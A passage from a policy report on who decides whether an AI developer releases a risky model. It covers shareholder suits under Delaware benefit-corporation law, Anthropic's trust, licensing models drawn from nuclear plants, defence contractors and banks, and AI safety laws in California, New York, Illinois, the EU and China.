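If the trustees did nothing, shareholders could sue. Section 367 of the Delaware General Corporation Law covers suits over whether the directors of a public benefit corporation have properly balanced investors' interests, other people's interests and the company's stated purpose. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

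At the offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A 2% stake would cost about $30 billion at the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation Vonk cites. Anthropic's share offering therefore made this kind of suit much easier to bring, and a well-funded AI safety charity could probably afford the shares. At SpaceX, shareholders needed a stake worth about $53 billion to sue the directors on the company's behalf.

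People harmed by a model can't bring this kind of suit unless they own enough shares. Under Section 365 of the same law, the directors' duty to consider the public does not create a duty to any particular member of it. The PBC rules don't give Delaware's attorney general a special role in enforcing the balance, although she has one at OpenAI because its parent is a nonprofit. Even the LTBT probably could not sue, since it owns only one share, which it cannot sell, and it would have to give up its financial independence to buy $2 million worth of other shares.

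A plaintiff who can afford to sue is still unlikely to win. Section 365 protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. As with the duty to monitor safety, directors who discussed the tester's report before releasing the model would very likely be protected. The law also lets a PBC exempt directors who have no conflict from paying damages for getting the balance wrong. The plaintiffs would mainly seek a court order, and they would have to learn of the release in time to get one.

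These suits don't always favour safety either, since a shareholder who thought the board had held back a harmless model could bring one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The law doesn't determine the outcome in advance, because it requires directors to weigh the public's interests but not to put them first.

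According to Morley and colleagues, the company can also go to court to enforce the trust agreement against the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, only the company they oversee and some of its investors could therefore sue them, and both may prefer trustees who don't interfere.

### Doubts about the trustees

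The trust's defenders can reply that a slow power is good enough if the people subject to it expect the trustees to use it. If Amodei knows that the trustees can replace his board, he has a reason to settle a dispute before it reaches them. Parent companies control their subsidiaries in much the same way. But a parent usually receives regular reports and can dismiss managers without much risk to itself, while trustees who replaced the board might bring down the company whose mission they are supposed to protect. Amodei may therefore doubt that they would do it.

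Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas scholar, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. By 2026 only one of the original five, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee. The founders still have some influence, though it is less direct, because the trustees the board first chose elected their successors. Still, trustees chosen by investors would probably be less independent, and no public body has offered to choose trustees.

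The trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety is a more serious weakness. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who left in April 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. In 2026 the trustees included Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

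In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, Bernanke says that how AI turns out will depend partly on the institutions people build around it. He has a point, and few people know more about how overseers miss a crisis. Trustees whose job is to choose good directors may not need to understand a model's test results themselves, as long as they choose directors who do. Narasimhan and the trust's other well-known choice, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, have run large companies but are not AI safety researchers. The tester's report could therefore go from the safety committee to the trustees without reaching anyone who could tell whether she was right.

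Anthropic also has no clear public rule that dangerous releases must go to the board. Directors can't overrule a decision they never hear about, and trustees can't fairly blame them for it. The board has the legal power to review any release, even if no policy mentions it, but an executive who wants to release a model this week has little reason to remind the directors of that power.

The board could easily close this gap by passing a resolution that requires its approval for any model above a certain level of risk. It would not need the founders' 50.1% to do so. The trustees cannot pass the resolution themselves, but before they elect the next director, they can ask whether she would vote for it.

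## The case for a state licence: nuclear plants, defence contractors and banks

If Anthropic's board passed such a resolution, the next board could repeal it. Most of the protections described so far have the same weakness, because the people they restrain can change them. Executives rewrite safety frameworks, a board can alter its own committees, and directors and shareholders together can usually amend a charter. OpenAI's memorandum with California is harder to escape only because a state official must agree to any withdrawal. Supporters of licensing want to put every large developer in that position. A licence is state permission to do something otherwise unlawful, so a company cannot vote to drop conditions it dislikes.

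The developers' own record supports this argument. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard stopped them. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and complains that none took meaningful steps to back up those promises. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which paused training in 2026, though the company itself decided when to pause and when to resume.

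A licence can also raise the loss an owner expects from ignoring a safety objection. In the earlier example, the owner released a model early because he expected to gain $1 billion and lose only $500 million. Suppose his licence forbids a release while a safety objection is unresolved, and the regulator can close his $50 billion company if he breaks that condition. A 1% chance of closure adds another $500 million to his expected loss, and any higher chance makes the expected loss exceed the gain. The regulator can act before a disaster, so the threat of closure can deter him even though he could never pay for the damage a disaster would cause. But it deters him only if he believes the government would close a company that millions of customers depend on.

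### Who has asked for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Experts would write safety standards, developers would have to register and report to a regulator, and the regulator would be able to enforce the standards, for example by requiring a licence to release a powerful model, or even to train one.

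In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should regulate AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They compared AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does after shipping it.

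Rules that apply only to models would miss some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and a developer that quietly abolishes an important internal check. If OpenAI weakened its Safety and Security Committee, for instance, no test of its models would show it. They also warn that if the law covered only models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to test for those properties. They took no position on how strict the rules should be, so their paper does not propose licences, but it gives good reasons for any licence to apply to the company rather than to its models.

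Several proposals in 2026 went further. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would then need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. A company could lose its authorisation, and some decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill remained in committee in the autumn. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that Democrats won a majority in Congress in November, but it is unclear whether their moderates will support the bill.

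ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a regulator that would license frontier developers before, during and after development, and suggests that developers' fees could fund it. Before Anthropic listed its shares, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an essay in Common Dreams, called on Congress to forbid AI companies from going public without a federal licence. It said Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Such commitments give a company a strong reason not to pause, so the essay's proposed licence would include a power to stop training or deployment that no computing contract could override. Anthropic went public in November without any such condition.

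Other proposals would let the government block a model without requiring the developer to get permission first. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would license the organisations that assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill has similar thresholds, but the government would also need a judge's approval (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate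 draft with a blocking power and a legal duty of care for AI companies.

Requiring approval before release moves the burden of proof from the government to the owner. Under Anthropic's draft, to stop the owner from releasing the tester's model this week, someone in government has to hear about her objection, gather evidence and persuade a judge before the release. If the owner needs approval first, the model stays off the market until he has made his case.

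ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) falls between them. It proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks, without requiring a licence. The regulator could never lower the level of safety those standards require, and they would cover internal use as well as release. Government examiners would check each developer continuously, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or a release for 72 hours and would have to ask a court for any extension. ARI also suggests that a developer should halt until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate has been settled, which is almost exactly what the tester wants.

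### Nuclear plants

Since 1954, private companies have needed a federal licence to run American nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Act also barred the regulator from licensing any company that it knew, or had reason to believe, was owned, controlled or dominated by a foreign individual, company or government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) sets out this rule and its recent exceptions.

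The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has interpreted control broadly. Under its 1999 guidance, a foreign interest controlled a company if it had the power, direct or indirect, to decide matters affecting the company's management or operations, whether or not it used that power. A company with a large foreign investor could still get a licence by offering a "negation action plan", which reserved certain decisions for people the investor could not direct.

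EDF, the French state-backed utility, accepted such a plan in 2009 when it bought 49.99% of the nuclear business of Constellation, an American power company. Each partner chose half of the directors, but the chairman, an American chosen by Constellation, had the casting vote on safety and security. EDF therefore could not outvote the Americans on whether a reactor was safe to run, though it kept a say in budgets and strategy. A committee of US citizens advised on whether EDF had gained improper influence.

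EDF and Constellation also planned a new reactor, Calvert Cliffs 3, in Maryland. Constellation left the project in 2010 after a dispute with the government over the price of a loan guarantee, making EDF the sole owner. An NRC licensing board ruled in 2012 that the project could not have a licence, and the commissioners let the ruling stand in 2013. K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026) attributes the project's cancellation to the ban on foreign ownership, though falling gas prices had also made new reactors hard to pay for. Reserving safety decisions for Americans was enough when EDF owned just under half of a company, but not when it was the sole owner.

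In the South Texas case, NRG Energy, an American company, owned about 90% of the venture planning two new reactors, and Toshiba owned about 10%. NRG stopped investing after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Toshiba then paid for most of the work. NRC staff concluded that a company paying nearly all the costs could dominate the project whatever its share of the votes. A licensing board disagreed in 2014 and accepted a plan that kept safety and security decisions under American control. The NRC granted the licences in 2016, but the reactors were never built, so the plan was never tested in a real dispute.

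The staff's worry also applies to AI. A company that pays for a laboratory's computing may be able to get its way by threatening to stop paying, even if it appoints none of the laboratory's directors. The board answered that funding alone is not control if other people have a protected right to decide. That is reasonable as long as those people can refuse the funder and still keep the plant safe.

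Congress loosened the ban on foreign ownership of reactors in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new regulation, the ban no longer applies to owners from 37 countries, namely India and most members of the OECD. Turkey, an OECD member, is still covered by the ban because of US sanctions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed that the rule would take effect on 7 July. EDF could now apply to own an American reactor outright, but the NRC would have to find that this would not harm national security or public health and safety. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the ban still covers plants that reprocess spent fuel or produce plutonium, and that the NRC has not explained how it will treat investors from other countries.

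The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* argues that the old rule had barred nearly all foreign majority owners and held back investment. The NRC says that the new rule neither adds nor relaxes any safety requirement. A French owner would have to meet the same technical standards as an American one and face the same inspectors. So Congress apparently thought that a reactor's safety depends mostly on licence conditions other than ownership. The change also shows that licence conditions are less permanent than their supporters suggest, because companies can lobby to have them changed.

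### Defence contractors

An American company needs a security clearance before it can work on classified contracts. If a foreign parent could use its power over the company to get classified information or disrupt the work, the company must limit that power or lose its clearance. The rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) enforces most of them.

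A parent that wants to keep a say in the business usually signs a special security agreement, which lets it put its own representatives on the subsidiary's board as long as outside directors outnumber them. The outside directors are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its parent, and the government must approve them. BAE Systems, the British arms maker, has long run most of its American business this way. The subsidiary may need a separate government decision before it can see the most sensitive material.

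A proxy agreement restricts the parent much more. The parent hands its votes to American proxy holders with security clearances, who also become directors and run the company independently. The parent still receives the profits, but it has a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling, merging or closing the business or mortgaging its assets.

Both agreements require the subsidiary's board to have a permanent government security committee. Its members are the outside directors or proxy holders, along with any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The parent's representatives may not sit on it. The committee makes sure the company protects classified information and obeys export rules, and it reports to DCSA every year on whether the company has kept the agreement.

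If an AI licence copied this arrangement, the tester's report would go to a safety committee that excluded the owner's representatives. The owner would help choose the committee's members, but only from people the government had approved, and could not replace them with allies during a dispute. OpenAI's safety committee has no comparable protection against the other Foundation directors.

However, the committee in a defence company has a much narrower job than judging whether a model is safe. Its members need to know who has seen a document, which they can check against a list. Oversight has also had gaps. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon did not systematically collect the information it needed to oversee contractors under foreign influence. The agency responsible has since been reorganised, but approving directors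 is not a complete safeguard unless someone also checks what they do.

### Banks

Bank regulators vet owners whatever their nationality. In Britain, anyone who wants to hold 10% or more of a bank's shares or votes needs permission first, and again before reaching 20%, 30% and 50%. The regulator considers the buyer's reputation and finances, and the people who would run the bank. In the United States, a company needs the Federal Reserve's approval to control a bank. A company has control if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares, chooses most of the directors, or has a controlling influence in some other way. The Federal Reserve may also look closely at stakes as small as 5%.

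The tests cover votes as well as money, so unusual share classes would not avoid them. If a regulator had similar powers over AI, Elon Musk would need its approval as SpaceX's controlling voter, and so would the company through which Anthropic's founders vote. Anthropic's trust might also need approval, because it elects most of the board.

American law also requires a bank's parent company to act as a "source of strength", which means it must be able to give the bank money if the bank gets into financial trouble. A similar rule for AI could make SpaceX pay for Grok's safeguards and, as far as it could afford to, for any harm Grok caused.

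Since 2019, Britain's largest banks have had to separate everyday banking from riskier activities, including most investment banking. The everyday business goes into a ring-fenced bank, which has its own board and must be able to make decisions independently of the rest of its group. The chair and at least half of the other directors must be independent. Its executive directors may not sit on the boards of group companies that do the riskier business. The parent still owns the ring-fenced bank and collects its dividends.

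Google was free to refuse when DeepMind's founders asked for legal independence, but bank ring-fencing rules require a parent company to give its subsidiary some independence. A similar rule for AI could require Alphabet to give Google DeepMind its own board, with a majority of members independent of the search and advertising businesses. Google DeepMind would still face commercial pressure, just as ring-fenced banks are still run for profit, but Alphabet could not settle a safety dispute with a single instruction.

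Britain also makes individual bank managers answer for their decisions. Under rules in force since 2016, people in certain senior posts need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

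A computer failure at TSB, a British bank then owned by Sabadell of Spain, tested these rules. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system built by a sister company. The system failed and locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the sister company was ready. A manager in his position could not simply accept assurances from another part of the group. His fine was small, though, and it came five years after the failure.

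The regulators have also used their powers to protect staff who raise concerns. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. A tester at an AI developer who wanted to complain about Sam Altman or Elon Musk would probably want a similar precedent in the AI industry.

| Industry | Who needs approval | What the owner may not decide | Who inspects | Main sanctions |
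|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, United States | The licence holder; anyone taking control of it; reactor operators, who hold personal licences | Under a negation plan, a foreign investor may not decide safety or security matters | The NRC, which has inspectors based at plants | Fines, an order to shut down, loss of the licence |
| Foreign-owned defence contractors, United States | The company; outside directors or proxy holders; key managers | Matters affecting classified work; under a proxy agreement, almost everything except a few very large transactions | DCSA | Loss of the clearance and the work that depends on it |
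| Banks, United Kingdom | Owners from 10%; senior managers | Under ring-fencing, the parent may not dictate the everyday bank's decisions | The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority | Fines, bans on managers, limits on business, loss of authorisation |
| Banks, United States | Companies from 25%, or less if they have a controlling influence | Whether to support a failing bank, at least in principle | The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Fines, orders, removal of managers, forced sale or closure |

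### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, shows how a licence can fail. In 2001 inspectors at other reactors found cracks in tubes that passed through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked plants of the same type to check for them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, did not want to close the plant for an inspection before a refuelling stop planned for the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

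When workers finally looked, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to keep the fuel from melting.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, which the NRC's chairman disputed. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections. It paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case, and juries convicted two employees, neither of them a top executive, of concealing information. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost the company far more than the fine and settlement, but FirstEnergy kept its licence.

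This is very close to the tester's dispute, because an owner wanted to keep earning money for a few more weeks and safety staff wanted to check something first. The regulator had the power to overrule the owner but compromised. The licence still did some good, because the NRC forced the inspection that found the hole. Without a regulator, the plant might have run until the lining broke.

Bank supervisors have made similar mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors found many of the problems but did not make the bank fix them in time. The owner's calculation in the example at the start of this section depends on whether he believes the regulator would close him down, and these cases suggest he might reasonably doubt it.

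### How well the comparison fits

The American rules on who can own nuclear plants and defence contractors exist mainly because foreign owners might serve foreign governments. An American who wanted to run a reactor to maximise profit would pass the ownership test. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders are all US citizens, so if Congress copied these rules word for word for AI developers, the rules would have almost no effect on the disputes described in this report.

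Supporters of licensing can reply that the tools work the same way whatever the reason for using them. A committee can exclude the owner's representatives whether the government fears the owner's loyalty to France or his desire to release a model before a competitor. The rest of a reactor's licence also deals with ordinary commercial pressure, since an American owner must meet the same safety conditions.

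The bank rules fit better because they deal with owners who gain from risks while others bear much of the loss. If a reckless loan is repaid, the bank's owners keep the profit, but if the bank fails, deposit insurance or taxpayers may cover part of the damage. The AI owner in the earlier example has the same incentive to take risks.

A harder problem is that there is no agreed way to tell whether a model is safe enough. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, and an NRC inspector can measure how much steel is left in a reactor lid, but an AI regulator would have no such measure. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, predicts in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that officials without a standard will refuse every request to release a model. He adds that nobody he knows in the Trump administration has experience in frontier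 AI.

But nuclear licences came before settled standards too. The US government licensed its first private reactors in the 1950s and did not adopt general design criteria for them until 1971. Until then, it judged each design largely on evidence the applicant supplied. This history is only partly encouraging. The agency that issued the licences was also supposed to promote nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974, partly because of that conflict.

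A licence could also begin with rules about who decides, which need much less agreement about science. It could require the company to send the tester's objection to an independent committee within a day, forbid the release until the committee had answered it, and require the regulator's consent before anyone removed the committee's members. An inspector could check all of this without knowing how dangerous the model was. The committee might still decide badly, but the owner could no longer decide alone or change the procedure just before a release.

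Speed is less of an obstacle if the state licenses the company rather than each model. A bank does not need permission for every loan, and a licensed developer could likewise release routine updates under its general licence and seek separate approval only for models that crossed a danger threshold. That would be much quicker than licensing a reactor, but somebody would still have to decide which models crossed the threshold, and the developer would have an interest in saying that its own did not.

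A national licence also applies only within the country that issues it. China has its own approval system, and DeepSeek could keep publishing model weights from Hangzhou that people in America could download. The Sanders and Casar bill would make international agreements US policy for this reason. The government could still require a licence to sell such a model in America, but it could do little to stop a criminal from running a copy at home.

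### Protecting the companies already there

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so they may welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, made this objection in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published the week of Altman's 2023 testimony. It also thought licensing would help China catch up. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences, shares some of the concern. He writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* that protection from competitors is no doubt important to those who propose licensing AI. He thinks the public should care more about rules of behaviour for everyone offering AI, with or without a licence.

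Supporters usually answer with a size threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger would exempt almost every startup. ARI's would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun training at least one extremely large model. A high threshold protects small companies, but it gives less protection to a company that is about to cross it and compete with OpenAI.

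Very few new banks opened in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis, and many people blamed regulation. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in the rules, because of low interest rates and weak demand for banking. The Federal Reserve is itself a bank regulator, and the estimate doesn't rule out that regulation discouraged some new banks. Still, it suggests that critics may blame licensing for barriers with other causes. In AI, the cost of computing probably keeps out more competitors than any licence fee would.

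### Who controls the licensor

A licence moves much of the power over safety from an owner to the government, which may use it badly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States already has such a system for frontier models. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, and The Straits Times reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and got approval for a broad release in July. Officials did not always refuse, as Ball expected, but nobody outside the government knew what standard they had applied. The administration completed a framework for such decisions in August but did not publish it.

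The Center, which leans towards the Democrats, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries that a president could use the same power to punish a company he disliked or demand changes to what a chatbot says about politics. Its example is a government that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Pentagon since February, so it had reason to wonder whether safety was officials' only motive.

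Supporters of licensing can use the same events to argue for a statute, since the government is already deciding which models the public may use. A law could make public what a developer has to prove, set a deadline for an answer, and let a judge review a refusal. The Center wants Congress to require most of these protections for any order restricting a model. But a statute does not guarantee these protections. Wilkins reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would give the head of the new department total authority to define "advanced" AI.

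Even with court review and published standards, a president could still choose the people who apply those standards. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner of the NRC, even though Congress designed the agency to be independent. Hanson said Trump had no cause to dismiss him. An owner who cannot change the licence conditions may therefore find it easier to win over the president who chooses the regulators.

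## What AI laws now say about who decides

The United States does not license AI developers, so no president can yet relax their licence conditions. Three states have passed safety laws for the largest developers. The European Union regulates the most capable models, and China reviews chatbots before the public can use them. If an owner wants to overrule a tester, it matters whether the law gives the decision to someone else and whether it lets an official stop the release. None of these laws clearly does both.

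### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists ten subjects that each developer's published safety framework must cover. They include how the developer reviews safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and which "internal governance practices" ensure that staff follow the framework.

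The company chooses those practices. Its framework could require the controlling shareholder's approval for every release or give an independent committee a veto, and either would satisfy this part of the law.

However, the company must then follow its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. If the framework requires a committee to review the tester's model and the owner releases it without the review, California's attorney general can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The owner in the earlier example expected a net gain of $500 million from releasing early, so the attorney general would have to prove 500 violations to cancel it. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. At that level, the attorney general would still have had to prove 50 violations.

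Laws that enforce a company's own promises also give it a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks Californian penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which leaves out some of the stricter promises in its Preparedness Framework. The campaign also notes that some critics accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. They said OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required for a model with that much hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. To settle such a dispute, a court would have to interpret OpenAI's own wording.

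The owner can also change the framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. The owner could therefore remove the committee's review, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

Under SB 53, parent companies matter only in deciding which laboratories are large enough to regulate. A developer's revenue is combined with that of its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner. Alphabet's revenue counts towards Google DeepMind's total, for example. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* suggests that affiliates might include major investors, but that seems unlikely for an investor like Microsoft, which cannot appoint OpenAI's directors. The law's duties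 fall on whoever trained the model or "initiated the training". A parent that ordered a training run might fit that description, but one that only ordered a release probably would not.

The law does more to protect the tester's job. If her work includes assessing serious risks, the company may not punish her for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If it fires her, she has to show only that her report probably contributed to the firing. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the report. These protections were not yet in force in September 2025, when Devin Kim says xAI fired him. They also don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

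She can also report anonymously inside the company, which must pass such reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The reports may reach them too late for a release planned this week. The law doesn't require the company to tell its parent's directors, so the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may have to rely on its separate rights to information.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The company could also argue that the tester's finding falls outside the law, however much damage the attack might do, because a person would be directing it.

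SB 53 does not let officials delay a release. The company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but it may do so when it releases the model. If a company breaks its framework, the law provides only for financial penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws to seek a court order after the Hugging Face break-in.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53, including the framework, the test for affiliates and the definition of catastrophic risk. A company must describe its internal governance "in detail", but it still decides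 who approves a release. New York's penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation, so the owner in the example would need to commit 168 violations before the penalties cancelled out his expected gain.

New York differs more in who supervises the companies. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. A large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a current disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs.

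The act doesn't let the office turn away a company because its safeguards are weak or its owner is reckless, as a licensing system could. A company that ignores the filing rule faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A full year of noncompliance would cost it $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

The statement must also list every owner with an interest of 5% or more if the developer is privately held. The threshold is 50% if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. The section does not specify whether an "interest" means shares or votes. If it means shares, SpaceX might not have to list Elon Musk, who has most of the votes but less than half of the shares, and Anthropic might list nobody.

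The office decides what information the statement must contain, so it could require each developer to name the person who approves releases and anyone who can overrule that person. This would answer the question that Anthropic's prospectus left open, though it would not stop a dangerous release.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first of the three state laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law also requires a published framework that covers internal governance. Its whistleblower rules and state disclosure requirement start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

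An auditor could find out whether a company follows its own procedure. If the framework requires a committee review, the auditor can check the minutes to see whether the committee met before the release. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and cannot forbid a release. If the framework leaves every decision to the chief executive, the company could still pass that part of the audit even if the chief executive ignored every warning.

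A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis from the California Assembly. The final law contains no such requirement, although the state passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

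### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to have this risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

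Commitment 8 of that chapter requires a company to allocate responsibility for systemic risk across all levels of its organisation. A large company can meet this requirement by having a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversee how it handles the risks. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risks. Another senior executive, who does not also run research or product development, supports and monitors their work. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate. The company must give all of them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

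This is much more specific than the American laws, and it resembles the three lines of defence that Jonas Schuett recommended. It would give the tester a senior executive to approach who is not responsible for releasing the product. But a chief executive can still make the final decision. Under the Code, the company may go ahead only if it has decided that the risks are acceptable, and that decision is not reserved for the overseeing committee.

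The Code also does not require a parent company to stay out of its subsidiary's decisions. The Act's duties fall on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A parent that sells its laboratory's model under the parent's brand can therefore be the provider. If xAI is now simply part of SpaceX, SpaceX is the most likely provider. Musk's control of SpaceX's votes does not by itself make him one.

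The Commission's powers over the model itself are stronger. It can demand documents, test the model, and require the provider to improve its safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, more than the $500 million the owner in the example expects to gain overall. The fine would deter him if he were nearly certain to pay it, but not if he thought he had an even chance of avoiding it.

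However, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it launches a model. The Commission has to learn of the problem, investigate it and justify its demand, which will usually take longer than a week. The tester's objection could still get the model withdrawn from Europe, but by then customers there and elsewhere would have started using it.

### China

China requires something closer to a licence. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices review the applications. The process is officially a filing, but they can refuse to accept it, and a company that launches anyway risks an order to suspend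 the service.

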